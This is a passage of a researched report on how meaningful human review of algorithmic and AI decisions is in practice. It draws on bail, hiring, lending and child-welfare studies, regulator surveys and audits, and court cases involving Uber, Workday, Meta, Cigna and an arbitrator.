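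In one study, judges' overrides of an algorithm's advice increased misconduct by defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing at random which defendants to release or detain against its advice.

The best judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for serious violence, and were then much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants.

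The researchers found that roughly one judge in ten was better than the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the better ones reliably. This makes it hard to let only the best judges overrule the algorithm.

Public pressure doesn't seem to improve judges' decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. This fits Albright's account of blame, since a judge worried about headlines has good reason to follow an official recommendation.

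### Hiring managers, recruiters and lenders

Hiring records also suggest that overruling a system can lead to worse results. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and people hired after its introduction stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still overrule the test. Those who more often hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available had workers who left sooner, even when they had similar applicants to choose from.

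The managers were not assigned at random, so this evidence is weaker than the bail study's. Some recorded overrides may be cases in which the green applicant had already taken another job. The comparison also uses managers' averages, so even a manager with poor results may have made some good exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues considered whether managers were giving up loyalty to get workers who were better in other respects, and thought it unlikely.

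*Voice AI in Firms* (2025), by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, describes an experiment in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than the human interviews, and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. Recruiters also gave more weight to a standardised test when the AI had done the interview.

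The voice agent made no recommendations, so the experiment didn't test whether recruiters catch bad ones. But it does show that software can affect who gets a job by gathering the information, even if a person makes every decision. This influence wouldn't have appeared in a log of the recruiters' overrides, because they had nothing to override.

Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar ran a randomised trial with the committees that decide on small-business loans at a bank. Committees given credit scores were more productive and passed fewer decisions up to managers. Their effort increased even when they only expected to receive a score later, possibly because a score makes careless work easier to notice. This is the opposite of the usual worry that a score makes people lazy, but the trial tested the effect of having a score, not the quality of decisions to overrule one.

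### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) reports more encouraging evidence from a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. The staff who take the calls use a risk score to help decide which ones to send for investigation. A technical fault had miscalculated some information about families' past contact with child welfare services, so some of the scores they saw were wrong. Staff followed the recommendation less often when the score was wrong.

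The fault was in effect an accidental seeded test, because it changed the score without changing anything about the family. Staff could still see the correct records in the data system, and they had the caller's account. If the score contradicted all of that information, they would have had enough reason to resist it even without knowing about the fault.

Bono's phishing analysts could also check the facts, but false "harmless" verdicts often misled them. One likely reason for the difference is habit. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes how hotline staff already used the call and the databases to make these decisions before they had the model, so the risk score probably added to checks they made anyway.

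The same paper explains why researchers can't simply rank these workers as Angelova and colleagues ranked judges. Different kinds of calls come in at different times, so someone on the night shift might look worse than a colleague just because her cases are harder. Even if workers follow wrong scores less often, they may still fail to catch most of them.

### The case against requiring a human decision

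These records are awkward for supporters of the bans, because a law that protects a judge's power to overrule the algorithm also protects overrides that do harm. If the bail estimate is right, judges' overrides led to roughly 750 additional cases of misconduct among about 31,000 releases in less than three and a half years. Overrides also hurt defendants, such as a low-risk man who goes to jail because his judge heard about a violent crime the day before.

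Outcomes can be observed only for people who were released, hired or given a loan. Angelova and colleagues dealt with this problem carefully and got similar results with several methods, so their finding is credible for that court. Most employers and lenders don't assign cases at random and can't do the same. They are more likely to compare raw outcomes, which can make sensible overrides look bad. In the bail data, people whom judges released against a recommendation to detain were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than those released in line with the algorithm. But the algorithm had rated the first group as riskier to begin with, so the gap could exist even if every one of those overrides was sensible.

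Decision-makers may also have aims other than accuracy. The law in that city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is fair to assess them on that basis. Sentencing judges have more to consider. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges were lenient with young offenders despite their high risk of reoffending, in line with a long tradition of treating the young as less to blame. If we counted only reoffending, we would record much of this leniency as error. Hiring also has several aims, and how long a worker stays is only one of them.

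Even if only accuracy matters, whether an algorithm outperforms a judge depends on how they are compared. The algorithm beat most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, yet the PSA did worse than the judge in Dane County. The studies differed in place and tool, but also in what they tested. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and compared how well the algorithm and the judges ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues assessed the PSA's actual recommendations, including how strict they were. A court that let a tool decide would adopt its threshold for recommending bail as well as its ranking, so a judge who ranks defendants less accurately could still make better decisions if the tool recommends bail for too many of them.

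The reply that a few overrides may matter more than all the others is harder to test. Suppose a lender's reviewers make 20 decisions a month worse by overruling a good model. Once in two years, a data fault leads the model to refuse 2,000 good applicants, and the reviewers approve 1,000 of them anyway. Over the two years, their overrides cause 480 mistakes and prevent 1,000, but a researcher who studied a year without the fault would have found only the mistakes they caused.

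The hotline case shows that staff can resist faulty scores. But a technician monitoring the model might catch the fault sooner and more cheaply, so the case supports having someone who can stop the system more than it supports having staff review every file.

Angelova and colleagues argue that no single oversight policy is right for everyone, because the effect depends on who does the overriding. They suggest teaching judges which facts are worth considering, and they don't conclude that courts should automate bail. An organisation could also require anyone who overrides the model to name a fact that the model didn't have. This rule would have suited the best judges and might have stopped some of the others from overriding it.

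### Older scores and newer models

Most of the systems in these studies are simple. The mid-Atlantic tool adds up points for factors such as age and previous arrests, and judges could do the sum themselves. They also knew what information the tool left out, and the best judges got their advantage from that information.

A language model can read the arresting officer's statement in addition to the criminal record. That might leave a human reviewer with less to add, and it would certainly make the recommendation harder to check by hand. Ben-Michael and colleagues used their Dane County data to assess a large language model as a replacement for the judge, and it made worse decisions than the judge did. They published that result in 2024, and models have improved so much since then that it is weak evidence about current ones.

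So far, the newer work has mainly improved the measurement. In Utah, Imai and colleagues obtained the officers' statements that the judges had read and used a language model to turn the text into data. This let them compare cases with similar arrest details, ages and criminal records. Older studies often had to leave out the arrest details, so a sceptic could always say that the judge had seen something the researchers hadn't.

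### What an override rate from live work can establish

Override rates vary widely in the bail studies, even for the same tool. In the table, a recommendation is lenient if it is to release the defendant (without cash bail, in the two PSA trials) and strict otherwise. The rows with a hidden PSA show how often judges disagreed with a recommendation they never saw.

| Court | Judge departed from lenient recommendations | Judge departed from strict recommendations | All departures |
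|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% | 18% |
| Dane County, PSA hidden | 15% | 57% | 30% |
| Dane County, PSA shown | 11% | 48% | 24% |
| Utah, PSA hidden | 80% | 15% | 58% |
| Utah, PSA shown | 72% | 16% | 52% |

Utah's judges overrode the PSA about twice as often as Dane County's. In both places, though, showing judges the PSA reduced their disagreement with it by about six percentage points. An inspector who saw only the override rates would probably have concluded that the PSA influenced judges much less in Utah, even though its net effect on agreement was about the same.

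A high override rate proves that reviewers can disagree with a system's recommendations and sometimes do. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, so those recommendations did not settle the matter in "almost all cases", as low credit scores did in the SCHUFA case. The judges followed 88% of the recommendations to release, which is much weaker evidence that they can disagree.

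Changes in the override rate can be more informative than its level. If a lender's rate falls from 8% to 1% in the month a new manager arrives, and neither the model nor the applicants have changed, an inspector should ask the reviewers what the manager told them. Inspectors should look as closely at differences between groups. In Kentucky, the overall rate would have hidden that judges treated a moderate score differently for Black and white defendants.

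But an override rate can't show whether the overrides were right. An organisation can measure the recommendation's influence by withholding it from the decision-maker in a random share of live cases, as both trials did. Every applicant still gets a human decision.

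## Surveys, inspections and audits

Few organisations hide AI recommendations from their staff to measure how much the recommendations affect decisions. Most evidence about ordinary workplaces comes from surveys, in which organisations describe their own human review, and from regulators, auditors and researchers who investigate directly. These outsiders tend to find less human review than the organisations report.

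### What the reassuring figures counted

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the likely costs and benefits of the UK regulator's new guidance, contains reassuring figures on human oversight. Among businesses that use AI, 84% say they check its outputs, 67% report significant checking and only 2% report no oversight. In finance, 55% of AI applications involve automated decision-making, but only 2% of those are fully autonomous. The ICO took these figures from two surveys, and their original wording supports a weaker conclusion.

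The figures on checking come from *AI Adoption Research*, published in January 2026 by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which commissioned 3,500 telephone interviews. The interviews took place between February and May 2025, although the ICO's footnote dates the research to 2024. The interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology at each business, and 700 of the businesses used AI. The 84% combines the 67% who reported "significant input or checking" with the 17% who reported "some". Another 10% reported "a little". "Input" is a questionable measure of oversight, because anyone who types a request into a chatbot has arguably given some. It is also unclear what question the businesses thought they were answering, because the report prints a different one, about staff numbers, under the results.

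Few of the outputs were decisions about people. Of the businesses that used AI, 85% used it to process or generate text. Only 26% of current and prospective users had AI in human resources or planned to. One firm described its oversight as having someone who knew the subject proofread a blog post, and only a few of the businesses interviewed at length had a specific procedure for checking outputs. The 84% is therefore mostly evidence about proofreading. The ICO acknowledges in a footnote that not all uses of AI involve automated decisions, but readers who see only the headline figure could easily miss this.

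The finance figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority. The firms reported that 55% of their AI uses had "some degree of automated decision-making" and that 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. The ICO misreported the second figure as 2% of the automated uses, which should be about 3.6% (2 ÷ 55). That error is minor, but the two organisations also define automated decision-making differently. The ICO uses the term for decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so the 55% can't all qualify if people take part in most of them.

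The 2% also leaves out many systems that decide some cases alone. According to the Bank of England, 24% of the uses with some automation were "semi-autonomous", meaning that the software makes a range of decisions itself and involves a person when a decision is critical or ambiguous. Lending software that refuses routine applications and sends difficult ones to a loan officer would be semi-autonomous, but each routine refusal would be a solely automated decision under data-protection law. Many semi-autonomous systems probably handle matters that affect no customer, such as computer faults, so the survey doesn't show how many make significant decisions.

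The number of AI uses is a poor measure of how many people they affect. A bank might have 40 uses of AI, and the only autonomous one might refuse 100,000 loans a year. The firms rated 62% of their uses as low in "materiality", but they could base that rating on the effect on their own finances. A system that refuses £300 overdrafts could therefore be rated low even if the refusals matter to customers.

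Another figure in the ICO's assessment depends even more on how companies describe themselves. In 2024, 1% of UK businesses that handled digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making, rising to 10% of large firms. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", and infers that the true figure is low because people remain involved. The ICO's report on recruitment, published the same month as the assessment, gives good reason to doubt that inference.

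### Behind the label "decision support"

For the recruitment report, the ICO spoke to over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Employers generally said that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers had to look at candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and manually select who went through to the next stage. By this account, a person decided on every candidate, but the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. Employers also couldn't consistently show what they had done to stop managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

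Review was uneven even within one hiring stage, as in the ICO's example of the red, amber and green scores. An inspector who asked only for the files of people who were hired would find thoughtful notes in most of them and might conclude that the review worked well.

The ICO's *Key findings* explains that employers who wrongly believed they weren't making automated decisions had therefore not told candidates about them or set up the protections that the law requires. Some employers had not completed a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of a system's risks, before they started. Many of the assessments that the ICO read fell short of the legal minimum. However, many employers had an ordinary procedure for contesting a rejection, which they could adapt.

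The ICO relied on employers who volunteered, did not audit them, and looked at their processes without checking what happened to any candidates. Employers who volunteer may be more careful than those who decline, in which case the problem is worse elsewhere. But the sample may also overstate the problem, because the ICO mostly saw tools for graduate schemes and for jobs with many applicants, where managers are most tempted to skip the low scorers. A small firm with 30 applications may well read them all, while one example in the ICO's report has 10,000 applications for 100 roles.

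Zinc, a background-checking company, surveyed 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals, and 37% said they automated rejections entirely, according to the ICO. The figure in the government's survey was much lower, at 2%, but the two surveys asked different people about different activities, so both results could be right.

After the conversations, the ICO wrote to the employers it thought were probably making automated decisions. The ICO's *Next steps* says the letters contained specific recommendations and a deadline for acting on them. *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (ICO, 2026) reports that 16 employers received letters and all have committed to improving. The ICO didn't name them, so rejected applicants can't find out whether the employer that rejected them was on the list, and outsiders can't check whether anything changed.

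DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), a law firm's commentary, predicts that many employers with large numbers of applicants will admit that software decides and provide the legal safeguards, because having people properly consider every candidate would be too demanding. It also treats the ICO's report as a strong signal that enforcement may follow. If the firm is right, the inquiry may make employers' notices more honest without increasing the number of applications that people read.

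In 2024, the ICO audited several developers of recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations. It noted that many suppliers had not designed or marketed their suitability scores for making decisions. Employers have used the scores that way anyway, and an audit of suppliers alone can't detect this.

### New York's missing audits

Outsiders can check compliance with New York City's Local Law 144 without employers' cooperation. Since July 2023, employers that use certain hiring tools have had to publish a bias audit and notify candidates. For their 2024 paper *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues searched online for both documents from 391 employers, with the help of 155 student investigators. They found 18 audits and 13 notices.

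These low numbers don't prove that any employer broke the law. An employer has to publish an audit only if its tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and it decides this itself without having to tell anyone. If 40% of the 391 employers, or about 156, used a tool that the law covers, the 18 audits would mean that only 12% of them complied, but if only 18 employers used such a tool, all of them complied. The employers' websites would look the same in both cases. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an employer that ignores the law can't be distinguished from one outside its scope.

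The same discretion may explain why nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often, and American employment lawyers commonly treat a figure below 0.8 as a warning sign. Perhaps few tools had lower ratios, but an employer could also respond to a low ratio by deciding that its recruiters have the final say and that it therefore doesn't need to publish an audit.

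The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to catch such employers. New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors criticised how the department handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, they reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the city had missed, while the city had found one. Some of the 17 may turn out to be lawful, and several could involve the same company, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

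The department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's press release, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduced. These employers most need checking, but the department can't find them through published audits, which come only from companies that already accept that the law covers them. Complaints depend on applicants, who often don't know that software screened them.

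By late 2026, the city had made few publicly visible changes. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. In August, however, employment lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) were still citing "significant enforcement gaps" as a reason for employers to watch the law. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, which may lead to better rules but doesn't require employers that published nothing to explain why.

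One solution would be to make every employer above a certain size file a short annual statement naming its hiring software and, if it thinks the law doesn't apply, explaining why. An employer that filed nothing would then be in breach whatever software it used. Employers would reasonably complain about the paperwork, and some would give false reasons. But a written reason would give inspectors something to check against the supplier's contract and the recruiters' accounts.

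### Fines for decisions that nobody reviewed

Data-protection authorities in the EU can demand documents and inspect systems, so they don't have to rely on volunteers or websites. Their best-known fines concern decisions that no one claimed to have reviewed. In 2023, Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software refused a credit card to a man with a good credit record and a high, regular income. In 2025, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 over similar refusals. Both authorities concentrated on what the companies told customers who asked for reasons. The Berlin bank had explained its scoring in general terms but would not say why it considered this man a bad risk.

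Italy's authority looked more closely at the software itself when it investigated Foodinho, a food-delivery company owned by Glovo. Foodinho's system gave riders a score that helped determine who could book shifts first. In 2021 the authority fined the company €2.6 million because it had not properly explained the system to riders, ensured that its results were accurate, or given riders a way to have a person review a decision. The authority fined the company another €5 million in 2024, after an investigation that began when a rider died in a road accident and the company's system automatically sent him a message deactivating his account.

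In these cases, as in the Uber case, the authorities didn't have to judge the quality of a review. If an employee had clicked to confirm each refusal, the authorities would have had to show that the click wasn't a real review. Spain's AEPD came closest to this question in its warning to the company that planned to score CVs. Mondaq reports that the company had said it audited the tool periodically and that the tool did not analyse sensitive characteristics. Neither fact would show that a recruiter could reach her own conclusion, because a fair and accurate tool can still make the decision.

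The Dutch data-protection authority's 2025 guidance on meaningful human intervention is meant to make such reviews easier to assess. It covers the reviewers, the technology, the work process and how the organisation is run. Examining all four is useful because a failure in one can make the others ineffective. For example, a well-trained reviewer achieves little if the screen doesn't show her the applicant's letter, or if her manager complains whenever she takes longer than a minute.

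Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* predicts that the European Data Protection Board's 2027 action on recruitment will test whether candidates can access their data and whether human review is genuine, regardless of what employers call their tools.

### What an inspector can ask for

Suppose an inspector visits the employer that received 1,000 applications and shortlisted 50. The employer says that its recruiter reviewed every rejection. The inspector could ask for the following:

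| Request | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The business case for buying the software | Whether the employer expected to stop reading applications | The promised savings may never have materialised |
| The data protection impact assessment | What the employer planned for the reviewer to do | The process may have changed since |
| The software's settings and their history | The pass mark, any pre-filled answer, and who changed them | The supplier may control some settings that the employer can't see |
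| Logs with timestamps | Which files the recruiter opened before the rejections went out, and how many she rejected at once | Shared accounts and pages that load automatically create false records |
| The staff rota | Whether the review was possible in the available hours (the capacity check) | Staff on the rota may have spent the day on other work |
| Training materials and test results | Whether reviewers learned about this system's typical mistakes | A course may cover data protection in general and never mention the tool |
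| Overrides, with reasons | Which recommendations reviewers change, and whether only a few people ever do so | A manager may have ordered some for show |
| Interviews with reviewers | Unwritten rules, such as a manager's dislike of overrides | Staff may fear for their jobs or have rehearsed their answers |
| A live demonstration | Whether a reviewer can find, understand and reverse a rejection | People take more care when someone is watching |

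The business case is easy to overlook because the finance department usually keeps it. If the recruitment team got its budget by promising to cut reading time from 50 hours to five, the employer can't also claim that a recruiter read everything.

Timestamps are most useful when the inspector separates them by score. Suppose the recruiter kept each of the top 50 files open for four minutes and never opened the other 950. The average across all 1,000 applications is 12 seconds, which might pass for a quick first look at each one. Splitting the log into high and low scores shows that the employer's claim is false, because the recruiter never opened the low-scoring files.

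The inspector, not the employer, should draw the files at random from the rejected applications. A small sample is enough to detect frequent skipping. If the recruiter never opened 30% of the rejected applications, a random sample of 20 will almost certainly include at least one unopened file. If she left only 2% unopened, the chance is about one in three, so 20 opened files don't prove that she reviewed every application.

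Some employers will have no logs, or will have deleted them. This should hurt the employer more than the inspector, since the AEPD told the Spanish company that the company itself must show its use of data is lawful. Since 5 October 2026, Spanish employers have generally had to tell employees in writing about any automated decision systems they use, and to explain the criteria and operating rules of those that decide working conditions, according to Mondaq. Unsuccessful applicants don't receive this statement, but it may help an inspector, who can compare it with the software's settings.

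Interviews work better after the inspector has read the logs. The inspector can then ask a recruiter what she looked at on the afternoon when she rejected 212 people within a minute. This is more productive than asking whether she reviews applications carefully, because she will say yes. She should be able to answer without her manager in the room, since the manager may be the reason for the quick rejections. She may say that nobody told her she could open the low-scoring files, or that the team had already discussed those applicants, in which case there should be notes or a meeting in the calendar.

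For the live demonstration, the inspector picks a rejected applicant and asks the recruiter to open the original application, explain the score and reinstate the applicant. They should use a copy of the system so that no one receives a false invitation. The recruiter may find that the software archives low scorers where she can't see them, or shows a score of 42 without any reasons. It may also send the rejection email even after she changes the result on her screen.

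## Court cases and investigations of individual systems

Unlike an inspector, a driver who loses his account or a patient whose insurer refuses to pay can't demand a demonstration. But they can sue or talk to a journalist, and a few have. The resulting cases give more detail about how reviewers work than any survey, although several of the best known still rest on allegations.

### Uber's fraud team in Krakow

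Uber accused four drivers of fraud and permanently closed their accounts. The drivers argued that software had made the decision, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber answered that its software only looked for signs of fraud, using dozens of rules, and that two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to examine other facts as well as the software's signal.

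According to the law firm De Clercq, Amsterdam's district court accepted Uber's procedure for closing accounts as meaningful human intervention in 2021. The court relied on Uber's explanation, which included a rule that two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown that its employees' work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that the employees worked remotely from Krakow, that the drivers had no chance to be heard, and that Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the employees had contacted a driver after a temporary block and based their decision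 on that conversation.

The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, which nobody disputed, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened. Uber's message to this driver also described the alleged behaviour, while its messages to the other three gave no specifics.

Uber had described the same process for all four drivers, so the interview seems to have made the difference. An interview happens outside the software and both sides can give evidence about it, though it doesn't prove that the interviewer was open to changing her mind. For the other three drivers, the court found that Uber had failed to prove that anyone's reading of the files in Krakow mattered. It did not find that nobody had read them. Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", and pointed out that the rulings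 concerned a few drivers whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020.

In two linked cases, drivers wanted to know how Uber and a competitor, Ola, used their data. Ola gave drivers a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile, and the court ordered it to explain how it used them in automated decisions. Uber had to explain how its software set pay and allocated rides. The court reasoned that each fare was a small decision, but together the fares determined what a driver could earn. A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 by splitting a significant decision into thousands of small ones.

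Both companies claimed that explanations would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that this did not justify withholding everything, and ordered them to disclose the factors their software considered and, in aggregate, how much weight each had. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), calls the rulings a partial victory because the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. In 2020, Austria's data-protection authority had granted a right to an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated. The Dutch limit creates a practical problem because a driver may need the explanation to find out whether software alone made the decision.

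The drivers did not get their information immediately after winning. In October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay two of them €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Personnel Today and Eurofound (2023). The judge thought Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model.

Uber's record fine in 2026 was for deactivating drivers with no human involvement. A newer collective action, brought by the foundation Stichting WIE International for drivers in seven countries, alleges that Uber also sets pay and allocates rides without human involvement. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the foundation's claim, cites a preliminary estimate by economists the foundation hired that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour. Uber can contest both the method behind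 the estimate and the legal argument.

### Workday's part in its customers' rejections

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many companies use to handle job applications, rather than the employers that had rejected him. He alleges that Workday's AI recommendations discriminate by race, age and disability. The case falls under discrimination laws, which apply whether a person or a machine rejects the applicant. It concerns whether a supplier can be liable for rejections that its customers issued. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of a federal court in California, let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

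In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim against Workday. Mobley's proposed group consists of people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations", according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. The judge found that the main question was whether Workday's system put applicants over 40 at a disadvantage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The parties could try to answer that question with evidence common to all the applicants, however much weight each employer gave the recommendations. Workday can still argue later that the applicants' situations differ too much for their claims to be heard together.

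This approach avoids the question of whether anyone reviewed the applications, because the alleged harm occurs when the software withholds a recommendation. Mobley could therefore prove that the recommendations were biased without showing that any recruiter accepted them without review. Similarly, SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score counted as a decision before any bank acted on it. Some employers may have read every application and hired older people whom the software ranked low, while others may have looked only at the top of the list.

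Workday lost several arguments in 2026. Lin rejected its claim that the federal age-discrimination statute doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice hurts one group more. Two federal appeals courts had accepted that claim in other cases, HR Dive reports. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that on 22 June she also allowed claims under California's employment law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from the state. She granted other parts of Workday's request to dismiss claims. In July she refused to let the company appeal before the end of the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. These rulings settle which claims can go ahead, not whether the software discriminated.

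### Who chose the names on Meta's layoff list

Meta began laying off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its workforce, on 20 May 2026. In July, 26 of the employees selected for layoff sued, alleging that AI systems had chosen them and had penalised people for disabilities and for medical or family leave. The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers* lists the systems named in the 71-page complaint, including an assistant called Metamate, employee-trained "second brain" agents, keystroke records, and dashboards showing how much each person used AI. According to the complaint, quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026), the layoff list did not come from "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work".

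Meta says the claims have no merit and that people made the decisions. According to the law firm Holland & Hart, the company says business leaders used documented, neutral criteria. On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to issue an emergency order stopping the layoffs, though he said the case raised "serious questions". He left open the possibility of an injunction after both sides present evidence about Meta's criteria and systems, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*.

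Both accounts could be partly true. Suppose an executive decides to dismiss the tenth of each department that software ranks lowest. The executive can truthfully say that a person chose neutral criteria, and the employees can truthfully say that no person considered whether they should go. One plaintiff alleges that her AI-adoption score fell after she took leave because the system counted her absence as a gap. A manager who knew about the leave and saw how the system calculated the score could have corrected it, but an executive who saw only the ranking could not have.

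The employees don't need to prove that the software decided alone, because they also argue that recording leave as poor performance affects women more than men (Fortune, 2026). That could be unlawful even if managers approved every name. Meta holds most of the evidence about who did what, so the plaintiffs have asked the court to order the company to preserve its data, models and documents.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

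In March 2023 ProPublica published an investigation of Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Insurance laws and regulations require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. They used it to deny over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 claims took ten seconds, according to the Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

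The average of 1.2 seconds per denial came from Cigna's internal documents. At that rate, 300,000 denials took doctors a total of 100 hours over two months.

In the 100 hours, the doctors could have spent a full minute on at most 6,000 of the 300,000 claims, so at least 98% got less than a minute. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, the reporters on the investigation, wrote that one doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. By the same capacity check, he had an average of 9.6 seconds per claim if he worked 160 hours that month and did nothing else.

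Individual claims may have taken much more or less time than the 1.2-second average. The former doctor's account of 50 claims in ten seconds works out at 0.2 seconds each, so either some claims took much longer or the recorded time included something else, such as a page loading. The average would still be 1.2 seconds if about one claim in 60 took a full minute and the rest took 0.2 seconds. The average covers only denials under this system, not the rest of Cigna's medical reviews.

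The average also doesn't prove that the denials were wrong. The Cigna Group says that PxDx deals with common, relatively inexpensive tests and treatments after the patient has had them. The software checks whether Cigna's published policy considers the procedure necessary for the diagnosis code the doctor submitted, and the doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a different code. A second might be enough to see that two codes don't match. But the patient's file may describe a condition that the code left out, and a reviewer who never opens the file won't see it. The ability to deny claims without opening files is therefore stronger evidence than the average, and it would matter even if each click had taken a minute.

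PxDx also shows that the problem doesn't depend on advanced AI. By Cigna's account, it compares codes with a policy that people wrote, which resembles the simple human rules that the ICO doesn't count as machine decisions. An insurer could therefore argue that people had already made the decision. A doctor would still have to review the claim, because that duty concerns the individual patient as well as the policy.

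Later testimony described pressure on reviewers in other parts of the company. In a follow-up article on the site of PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, former Cigna case reviewer Debby Day recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do the work properly in four minutes. Dashboards from early 2022 showed four minutes as the handling time for requests to approve expensive treatment in advance. Unlike PxDx, those targets left time to open a file, so the two practices raise different questions and shouldn't be merged into one accusation.

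Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued Cigna in federal court in California, alleging that it failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state insurance rules require. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable", according to The Hospitalist. The lawsuit relies on the same 1.2-second average, so it doesn't independently confirm that figure. A court could test the figure by ordering Cigna to produce the underlying logs.

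### An arbitrator suspected of using ChatGPT

John LaPaglia, a gamer from Connecticut, lost an antitrust arbitration against Valve, the company behind the game shop Steam. The arbitrator issued a 29-page award in January 2025, and three months later LaPaglia asked a federal court to cancel it. He argued that he had agreed to have a human arbitrator decide the dispute, and that this arbitrator had AI decide it instead.

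LaPaglia's evidence was circumstantial. The arbitrator had allegedly told the parties that he used AI to write articles and that he wanted to decide quickly because of an upcoming trip to the Galapagos Islands, according to Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* (2025). LaPaglia also said that the award contained false claims that nobody had presented at the hearing, including an unsourced remark about the gaming platform Roblox. He had asked ChatGPT about the text, and it answered that an AI had probably written it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), a post on a law blog, gives his use of the ChatGPT answer as one reason to doubt the claim.

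The blog is right to be sceptical, since a chatbot's opinion about who wrote a passage is very weak evidence. Invented facts are better evidence, but they show only that the arbitrator didn't check the text. The award could look the same whether he reached his own conclusion and then asked a chatbot to write it up, or asked the chatbot who should win. His notes and drafts, or a record of what he typed, might have shown which he did.

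In December 2025 the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the arbitrator's conduct. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that the Federal Arbitration Act doesn't by itself allow someone to bring such a case in federal court, and that LaPaglia didn't meet the conditions for bringing it there on another basis.

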